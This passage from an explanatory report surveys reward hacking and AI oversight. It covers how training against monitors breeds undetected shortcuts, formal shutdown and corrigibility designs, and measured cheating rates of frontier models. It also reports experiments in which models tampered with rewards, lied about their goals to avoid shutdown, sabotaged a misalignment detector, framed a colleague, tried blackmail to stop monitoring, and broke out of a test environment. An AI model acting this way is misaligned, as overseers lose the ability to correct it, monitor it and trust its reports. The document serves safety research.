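Training has cut the number of shortcuts by about 90 percent, but alarms have fallen by 98 percent, and the monitor now misses most of the shortcuts that remain. If these inconspicuous shortcuts score better than honest work, further training will make them more common, with few alarms to reveal the increase.

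Limiting a system's foresight or influence can prevent deliberate interference, but not this kind of selection. To avoid that, developers have to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. Even then, if they train 20 models and release the one with the fewest alarms, they have still selected against the monitor. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that it modified a new classifier for its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

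Uneven checking can also distort what people learn from a system. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) proves that when people check surprising reports more often, the best-scoring report is closer to their expectation than the truth is. Suppose people expect a value of 0 and the true value is 10. The chance that they check a report is 10 percent, plus 2 percentage points for each unit between the report and 0. Because their checks are imprecise, a truthful report loses an average of 25 points when checked, and an inaccurate report loses a further amount equal to the square of its error.

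A truthful report of 10 has a 30 percent chance of being checked and an average loss of 25 if it is, so its expected loss is 7.5. A report of 9 has a 28 percent chance of being checked and an average loss of 26 if it is, so its expected loss is about 7.3, and the slightly false report scores better. Training on such a score would push reports towards what people already believe, which would weaken the feedback that could show those people they were wrong.

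People can lose feedback simply because nothing rewards it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents trained on collective rewards and tested in scenarios involving misconduct. They kept refusing to take control from humans, approve unsafe products or join an attack. They also continued to recognize what was wrong, with one exception late in training. But during training they became less likely to report the problem to humans in two of the three oversight scenarios. One possible reason is that training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside their group. Blind selection could therefore explain the decline, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

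*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on interviews with 25 experts to consider how such pressures might affect the auditing, monitoring and investigation of AI systems more broadly. According to UK AISI's summary, much current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode without effective intervention.

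The damage could compound if the monitors are themselves AI systems. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* points out that people increasingly need AI help to oversee AI, but can rely on that help only while they can catch and fix uncooperative tendencies in it. If they fall behind, they can no longer rely on the help they need to catch up. More capable AI could also strengthen oversight, because it can build better monitors as well as evade them. EleutherAI concludes that verbal argument cannot settle which effect will be stronger, and proposes a quantitative model.

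### Why patches lead to the nearest unblocked strategy

When developers find a shortcut, they usually ban or penalize it. Suppose three shortcuts are worth 9, 8 and 7 points on average, and honest work is worth 6. If developers ban the 9-point shortcut, the system switches to the 8-point one, and if they ban that too, it switches to the 7-point one. Honest work becomes the best choice only after they have blocked every shortcut worth more than 6. Writers on alignment call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because the system switches to the best remaining option, which is often similar to the one developers just blocked.

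*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows the same pressure on correction. In a small grid, an agent has to cross a square that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. With no special measures, the agent's best policy is to walk straight to its target and refuse any request. If designers ban refusal, its best policy is to detour to a button that prevents requests. If they instead reward it for accepting requests, its best policy is to loop back over the square to trigger one.

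Designers could penalize both refusal and the button in this grid. In a realistic setting, they would have to list every way of preventing a correction, including ways they had not thought of but the system might find.

A badly worded ban can make matters worse. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, favours giving AI systems absolute prohibitions, which no amount of other value can outweigh. Such a system might prefer that nobody press its shutdown button but still accept a duty not to interfere. Barrington acknowledges that the system would have a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, and that using one could be as bad as the forbidden act or worse. The safeguard therefore depends on how precisely designers can state the duty.

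Patching can still work when there are few shortcuts or when each new one takes more effort than the last. In the example with three shortcuts, three bans are enough. Patching becomes unreliable when a more capable system can find shortcuts faster than people can block them.

### Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in *Corrigibility* (2015). Under their definition, as quoted in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems.

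Designers can seek these properties by removing the agent's stake in the outcome. In the car factory, Holtman found that the incentive to lobby disappeared when an electric car earned exactly 2 points after the button press. At 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Designers would have to find the exact value before switching the agent on, because if people set it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it.

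Under utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent itself calculates its compensation for being shut down. If it expects 50 points from continuing, it receives 50 points when people shut it down. It therefore has no reason to prevent or cause the shutdown.

This balance is easy to upset because compensation makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, so even a trivial benefit can determine what it does. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a version in which the agent can avoid the situation where people would be able to press the button. If avoiding it loses the agent 0.1 points, the agent leaves the button alone, since 50 is more than 49.9. If avoiding it gains 0.1 points, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else, the agent avoids it, since 50.1 is more than 50.

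Indifference also gives an agent no reason to keep shutdown working. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered did not stop an agent from building other agents that ignore shutdown commands. Carey and Everitt add that an indifferent agent need not maintain equipment it would use only during shutdown, or make sure people have the information they need to give the right instruction. A later variant, causal indifference, has the agent prepare for a shutdown command without trying to make one more or less likely. This removes the incentive to build disobedient agents but still gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

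Holtman's design adds a safety layer to the agent's reward function. It provably satisfies all five formal criteria that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button, including the one about building other agents. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile" worlds, in which nothing is strong enough to break the safety layer. Holtman later described an agent that met every criterion but was still less corrigible than people would ideally want, so the criteria may be incomplete.

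### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, applies a form of indifference to an agent that acts and learns over many steps. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for an outdoor job and 6 for an indoor one, but people stop half of its outdoor jobs because of rain. If it learns from the average result, it will value outdoor jobs at 5 points and stay inside. The interruptions change its preferences, even though people only meant to keep it dry.

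A safely interruptible agent learns what its actions would be worth if nobody interrupted it. It continues to value outdoor work at 10, but stops when people tell it to. Hudson describes the agent as pursuing its original goal until it receives the signal, then following a separate rule for shutting down.

The method treats the interruption as something outside the problem the agent is solving. Hudson notes that it works only in settings where the agent's model of the world includes neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. This may be true of a robot that learns simple routines, but it is not true of a system that knows who sends the signal and can act on that person or on the equipment.

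### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an agent that tries to serve a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Because of this uncertainty, the agent can learn about those preferences from a shutdown command.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of benefiting the human by 10 points and a 40 percent chance of harming the human by 10 points. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a well-informed human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The agent therefore gains 4 points over acting at once by letting the human keep control of the off switch.

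That advantage depends on how uncertain the agent is and how often the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40 percent. If the agent is instead 95 percent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the human makes a mistake, so it has an incentive to disable the switch.

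Carey objects that this agent obeys only if its designers have correctly programmed what it is uncertain about. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. A programming error has a 10 percent chance of having reversed a sign, which would make the system treat the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. A system with this error will take the risky action whatever the human says, because both values exceed 1.

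The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which subtracts 2.5 points on average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected score is negative whatever instructions they give. Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. The command gives a faulty system no reason to stop, because it does not change the system's estimate that the risky action is better.

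If designers hard-code the shutdown command instead, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This yields 1 point when the system works and 0 when it does not, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty system can find a way around the switch, the expected loss returns.

The objection is strong because developers want an off switch mainly for when they have made a mistake elsewhere. The original theorem still shows that the right kind of uncertainty makes deference worthwhile. But it does not guarantee that a system with mistaken beliefs about human preferences will defer, and no observation will correct those beliefs if the true preferences are not among the possibilities the system considers.

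Carey and Everitt propose imposing the desired behaviour directly. The system must obey shutdown commands, make sure the human would issue one whenever needed, and remain safe to switch off at any time. The last condition stops it from making itself indispensable. They prove that such a system does not leave the human worse off on average. But to apply the conditions exactly, designers would need a formula for what is good for the human, and if they had one, they could have the system maximize it instead.

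### Short horizons and human approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-Myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds human foresight to myopic training. The system still receives no credit for an action's later results, but a person estimates the action's likely long-term value, and the system learns to choose actions that score well on that estimate.

If the system that can cut its detection rate from 30 to 10 percent loses 1 point by doing so, interference followed by the shortcut totals 7 points, against 6 for honest work. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore strengthens both the interference and the shortcut. Under MONA, the later gain does not count towards the first step. Unless the person reviewing that step approves it, the step only loses a point, so training does not favour it. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, provided people recognize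 the value of each step.

MONA fails if a reviewer mistakes a harmful step for a useful one. It also does not prevent exploits that a short-sighted system can complete in one step, including actions that win approval by misleading the reviewer. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* explains why adding another AI system to help the reviewer does not remove the incentive to mislead. The system's behaviour can still affect the human's preferences, which in turn affect its feedback, so the system can gain by influencing those preferences. It can now also gain by deceiving the helper.

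Later results can also shape a short-horizon reward indirectly, if reviewers see which actions eventually produced high scores and approve similar actions next time. Reviewers can avoid this by relying only on their own foresight, but then the system will not learn good plans whose value they fail to see. Developers who want performance beyond human judgement will therefore be tempted to weaken this protection.

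Hudson tries to avoid that loss of performance by using the system's own predictions instead of a person's. The system can refuse any update at no cost, and its reward for each action is what it predicts it would earn under its original goal if it did refuse. It receives this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. In the grid with the shutdown square, the values might look like this, with a bonus of 0.1:

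| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent no longer has a reason to take the detour because it can refuse the update without penalty, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. Designers do not have to list every way of preventing an update, since any method that reduces the agent's reward is now worse than going straight to the target.

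The method has a limit similar to that of utility indifference. If an action blocks updates without losing any reward, the system has no reason to prefer the alternatives, so designers must make sure that disrupting the update channel always loses at least a little reward. The system must also predict its rewards accurately. In Hudson's grid-world experiments, the method produced the intended behaviour. A version that only changed a language model's prompt sharply reduced how often models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to reduce performance substantially. Hudson proves that this one need not, but the proof compares ideal agents that already choose optimally, and training may not produce such an agent.

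## How often current AI systems cheat, and whether capability makes it worse

Finding out how often AI systems cheat requires tests, because payoff calculations can show only when cheating would benefit them. The best-known early evidence that capability makes the problem worse is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt rewarded agents on proxies that differed from the true objective, in simulated settings such as traffic control and epidemic policy. They varied the agents' capability by, for example, enlarging their neural networks or training them for longer. The more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective.

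In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average journey and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge onto a motorway, but agents with larger networks made them wait on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast. The behaviour changed abruptly as network size increased, so anyone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of it.

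Those agents learned from the proxy alone. Developers also train today's language models to follow instructions, so a newer model could be both more capable and less inclined to cheat. But Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, says recent models have "an increased propensity to cheat, lie, and scheme" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). The results of two sets of tests from the second half of 2026 are more mixed.

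### Rates on hacking tasks and on ordinary tasks

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to hack into a simulated system, within set limits, and find a hidden string of characters. AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target.

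The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists the rates, each from 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. The differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably is not.

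AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that how developers train a model, including its alignment training, substantially affects how much it cheats. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out a trend. They also cover a much narrower range of capability than the agents Pan and colleagues trained.

The rates are also lower bounds, because AISI searched the transcripts for cheating with a language model, which may have missed some. If such a monitor caught 90 percent of a weaker model's cheating but only 60 percent of a stronger model's, true rates of 10 and 15 percent would both appear as 9 percent.

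When asked, the models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood what was allowed. But misunderstanding is a poor explanation for cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Often the written reasoning did not discuss the cheating.

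In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software components deleted a large file that another team was still using.

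| Model | Developer | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain. But the gap between them and the two models at the bottom is far too large to be noise.

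GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models and have some of the lowest cheating rates, so capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats. This comparison does not isolate the effect of capability, because the companies also train their models differently. Capability could still increase the pressure to cheat, but the results suggest that training can outweigh it.

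### Why the two sets of rates cannot be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of AISI's runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent of Gray Swan's, but the tests differed, so these rates don't establish an elevenfold drop in cheating between the two models. AISI used hacking tasks, in which attacking the wrong system is an obvious way to cheat, and counted unsuccessful attempts. Gray Swan used ordinary tasks with different opportunities to cheat. It also gave all 25 scenarios equal weight, so an average of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

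Task difficulty also affects how often a model cheats. Suppose a model never cheats when it can solve a task honestly, but cheats half the time when it cannot. Its cheating rate will be 5 percent on a test where a tenth of the tasks are too hard for it, and 30 percent on a test where six-tenths are. A more capable model with the same disposition would cheat less on either test because it could solve more of the tasks.

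In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the models' training suppresses cheating only when they can solve the task honestly. If so, greater capability has opposing effects on cheating, because models can solve more tasks honestly but people also give them harder ones.

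The environment also made a large difference to how often models cheated. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple measures to secure the environment cut cheating by the same models by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent of the original rate, without reducing their success at the tasks. That works out to a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

Agents can become more likely to cheat when they see other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated. Most agents also copied cheats that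 the record labelled as rejected.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Tests of a single agent may therefore greatly underestimate how often a team of agents would cheat.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2 percent of them and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2 percent. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. These figures exclude milder cases and include behaviour that the other studies would not count as cheating, so they do not show that agents cheat less in everyday use than when tested.

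### Ambiguous instructions as a cause

Some apparent cheating may come from conflicting instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that used theories from criminology to study why AI agents break rules. The agents received 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one specification asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation and capitalization, but one of its tests required the program to reject a palindrome that contained punctuation and capital letters.

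Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An honest solution could not meet both demands. The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the faulty test. Each model made 120 attempts across the tasks, under varying amounts of pressure and with or without a notice that a human auditor would review its changes.

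| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of those runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti then added guidance that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs that followed, and in all but one of them the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. In the matching runs without this guidance, the five models that cheated had done so 88 percent of the time.

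This is strong evidence that the models could do the task honestly and that unclear priorities caused much of the cheating in this experiment. But besides settling the priority, the new guidance included an instruction to leave the test failing and explain why, and an assurance that reporting a conflict was acceptable. Any of these additions might have helped, and the experiment did not test them separately. The researchers also added this condition after the main study, so it was not part of their registered plan.

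Ambiguity also doesn't explain what many agents told their users. In 97 percent of the runs with cheating, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning, and in about a third it called its own approach a hack or cheating. But agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 30 percent of these runs. An agent that had made an honest choice between two instructions would have had no reason to hide it. Ambiguity is a better explanation for Kimi K3, which usually did explain the conflict, than for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which never did and often described its code as following the specification.

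The notice about a human auditor cut Kimi K3's cheating rate from 95 to 43 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97 to 75 percent. DeepSeek and Qwen thought about detection more often when they saw the notice, but their cheating rates hardly changed. The combined effect for the models in the original plan was too uncertain to count as a finding. A threat of detection might deter more reliably if agents had actually been checked during training, but the experiment did not test this.

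A model's answers to hypothetical questions were a poor guide to its behaviour. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Kimi K3 chose a shortcut in any of 200 written dilemmas, but both cheated in most of the programming runs.

Clear instructions are a simple remedy when people can foresee the conflict, but they cannot settle conflicts that nobody foresaw. Some models, including the two Claude models, handle an unstated priority correctly without them. Models also do not always obey clear instructions. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while they refer to it in their reasoning.

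### Real work without permission

A system can also break the rules while doing more of the work its designers want. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, distinguishes this from falsifying the measure. Shen trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) on simulated office and software tasks. In each task, the agent could get an acceptable result within the rules, but at least one way of breaking them earned more reward than any permitted plan.

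In one task, the agent completed jobs with the help of an external service that it could call only a limited number of times. The reward accurately measured completed work but ignored the limit, although the instructions stated it. Shen trained one version of the model on this reward alone and another with a penalty of 1 for any recorded violation. The work scores in this table run from 0 to 1:

| | Starting model | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
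|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules when calls were limited | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work completed when calls were limited | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed when extra calls were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the model better at the work even when extra calls were allowed, so it had gained real ability. The training also nearly tripled how often the model broke the rules. An evaluator who checked only the quality and amount of work would have seen the improvement and missed the rule-breaking.

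In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, and the reward depended on the published report. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while actual repair work declined. Inspecting the software would have exposed this. The work in the first task was real, so to detect the unauthorized calls there, an evaluator has to check what the agent had permission to do.

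Rule-breaking also spread when only some of the training tasks rewarded it. When a quarter of the tasks did, the model broke the limit for extra reward in 18.8 percent of attempts, compared with 81.3 percent when every task did. After further training on the mixed tasks, the rate reached 97.9 percent.

In theory, the penalty works if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rules. If the best permitted plan scores 0.70 and the best prohibited one 0.95, any penalty above 0.25 gives the permitted plan the higher score. Shen's simulations recorded every violation. A real monitor would miss some, so developers would need a larger penalty for the same effect.

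In the experiment, further training on a task improved the model's ability and increased its violations, which supports one part of the claim about capability. Shen tested only one model size and says it remains unknown whether the effect grows with size.

### How cheating distorts estimates of capability

Researchers need to measure capability accurately to relate it to cheating, but cheating also interferes with that measurement. In a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task by using a solution from the internet and one of o3 doing so, too few to change a score much.

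The distortion was much greater when METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate therefore depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

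| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves 4 honestly, fails 6 honestly and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The evaluator can't tell from any of these rates how many of the 10 tasks the model could have solved honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably underestimates the model's ability, and counting them as successes probably overestimates it. Discarding them leaves little evidence about long tasks, and METR lost all its data for several such tasks.

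METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other test results and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

This uncertainty also affects any comparison of capability with cheating. Counting successful cheats as successes makes models that cheat more look more capable and could create a false link between the two, while counting them as failures makes those models look less capable and could hide a real link. Researchers could avoid this by measuring capability on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, or by training versions of one model to different levels of ability while keeping everything else the same, as Pan and colleagues did with much simpler agents.

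### How often systems cheat and how much harm one success can do

A cheating rate gives every case the same weight, even though some cases do far more harm than others. Suppose one system cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and each case wastes an hour of someone's time. Another cheats on one of 1,000 tasks, but destroys records that take 5,000 hours to reconstruct. The second system cheats one hundredth as often but causes 50 times as many hours of lost work.

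User reports suggest a similarly uneven distribution. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaviour by AI agents, most of them about problems other than reward hacking. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible in 40.7 percent and severe in 3.4 percent. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic incidents, so these figures don't measure how often severe harm occurs per task.

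Counting incidents is difficult too. In a separate set of 122 test runs in July 2026, AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits, in 10 of the runs. Most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Counting each action separately would therefore overstate the number of independent failures, while the share of runs affected gives little indication of how far that agent went.

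In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment to look for the answers and gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a table of cheating rates, an incident like that would count the same as a program with the expected test answers written into its code.

More capable models can be more dangerous even if they cheat at the same rate. A model that can write only short programs has few ways to cheat that would harm anyone. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging when they succeed. Wider use can also increase the harm. If the rate of cheating fell tenfold but people gave the systems 100 times as many tasks, there would still be ten times as many incidents.

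### What a falling rate can show

Some developers report that cheating and related misbehaviour are becoming less common. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models faced the same tasks, so this comparison is more informative than one between AISI's rates and Gray Swan's. This result and Gray Swan's low rates for GPT-6.2 are together good evidence that later OpenAI models misbehave less in ways that current tests can detect.

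A drop in flagged misbehaviour is weaker evidence about the misbehaviour that tests miss than about the misbehaviour they catch. If a model is flagged half as often, it could be misbehaving half as often, or just as often but less visibly.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice more serious problems too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

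If people always treated a fall in measured cheating as a sign of hidden cheating, no result could reassure them. How much a fall should reassure them depends on how developers achieved it. If they trained a model against the same monitor that later measured its misbehaviour, the fall is little evidence that the model misbehaves less. METR regards it as a good sign that OpenAI does not train against the model's written reasoning, which puts less pressure on the model to hide its intentions. A fall is more convincing if it also appears in tests not used in training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private partly for this reason.

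Tests can also detect cheating without relying on a monitor's judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. If cheating fell on such a test, concealment would be an unlikely explanation. But the test covers only the loopholes its designers planted, and a model may avoid those while exploiting others.

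A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test, or because it believes its grader rewards honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint did in the study of beliefs about graders. In either case, it may behave differently in ordinary use. Even if the measured rate of cheating is low, any cheating that training did reward may have affected the model's behaviour in other ways.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out by testing. If a model cheats in none of 200 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would cheat about 15,000 times in a million tasks. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million runs with no cheating, on tasks like those people actually give the model. Because testing can miss rare but very harmful actions, developers also need to limit what a system can access if it does cheat.

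## Whether learning to cheat spreads to tampering and sabotage

A model that cheats on a programming test does little direct harm, but the cheating would matter much more if it made the model more likely to tamper with its reward or sabotage its monitors. Poor safety training could cause both the cheating and the more serious behavior, so finding them in the same model would not prove that the cheating led to the rest. Researchers have therefore trained models in settings where cheating is rewarded and compared them with similar models that had not practiced cheating.

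### From flattery to reward tampering

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks, each allowing more serious cheating than the last. At first, a model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it access to a version of its own code, where it could increase its reward by editing the reward function. The model had never trained on this last task, so any tampering had to carry over from the earlier ones.

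The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of those. A comparison model with no experience of these tasks never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably no higher than about 3 in 100,000. Training on the earlier cheats therefore made tampering much more common, but it remained very rare.

Anthropic also tried to undo the effect by training the model to stop flattering users. This substantially reduced tampering, which is further evidence that the two were linked. But the model still tampered more often than the comparison model, so correcting the visible flattery did not fully remove the hidden tampering. Adding general training in being helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering.

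The set-up was artificial, in that the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models they were in training, and gave them a private space to plan in. The comparison model had also missed the whole series of tasks, not just the practice at cheating, so it might have tampered less partly because it had not learned how these environments worked. Anthropic made no claim about how often the models then in use would tamper in realistic settings.

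### Cheating in real coding environments

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment using programming environments from the company's real training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat as they expected. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to do so.

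The model's training had rewarded only cheating on programming tasks, but it also lied about its goals and sabotaged corrective feedback. In one example, a user asked the model about its goals. It reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown, so it lied and said it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

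Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow fault produces misbehaviour in unrelated situations. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem was fixed.

Outsiders could not check the experiment directly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that both Anthropic studies used closed models and reported few training details, which makes it hard to know whether the results extend to other models.

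At UK AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the 2025 experiment with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In one version, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, which the prompt did not mention. The comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

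Two of the tests afterwards concerned human oversight and control. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In the other, it learned of plans for a system that would detect misalignment, and had information it could use for blackmail to stop them. These are the results for the runs that learned to cheat after training on the documents:

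| Model and run | Framed the colleague | Tried to disrupt monitoring | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

For Olmo 32B, the average was significantly higher than in the comparison model. Olmo 7B had higher rates, but the evidence for it was weaker because the comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment. Most of the increase in both models came from the test with the colleague.

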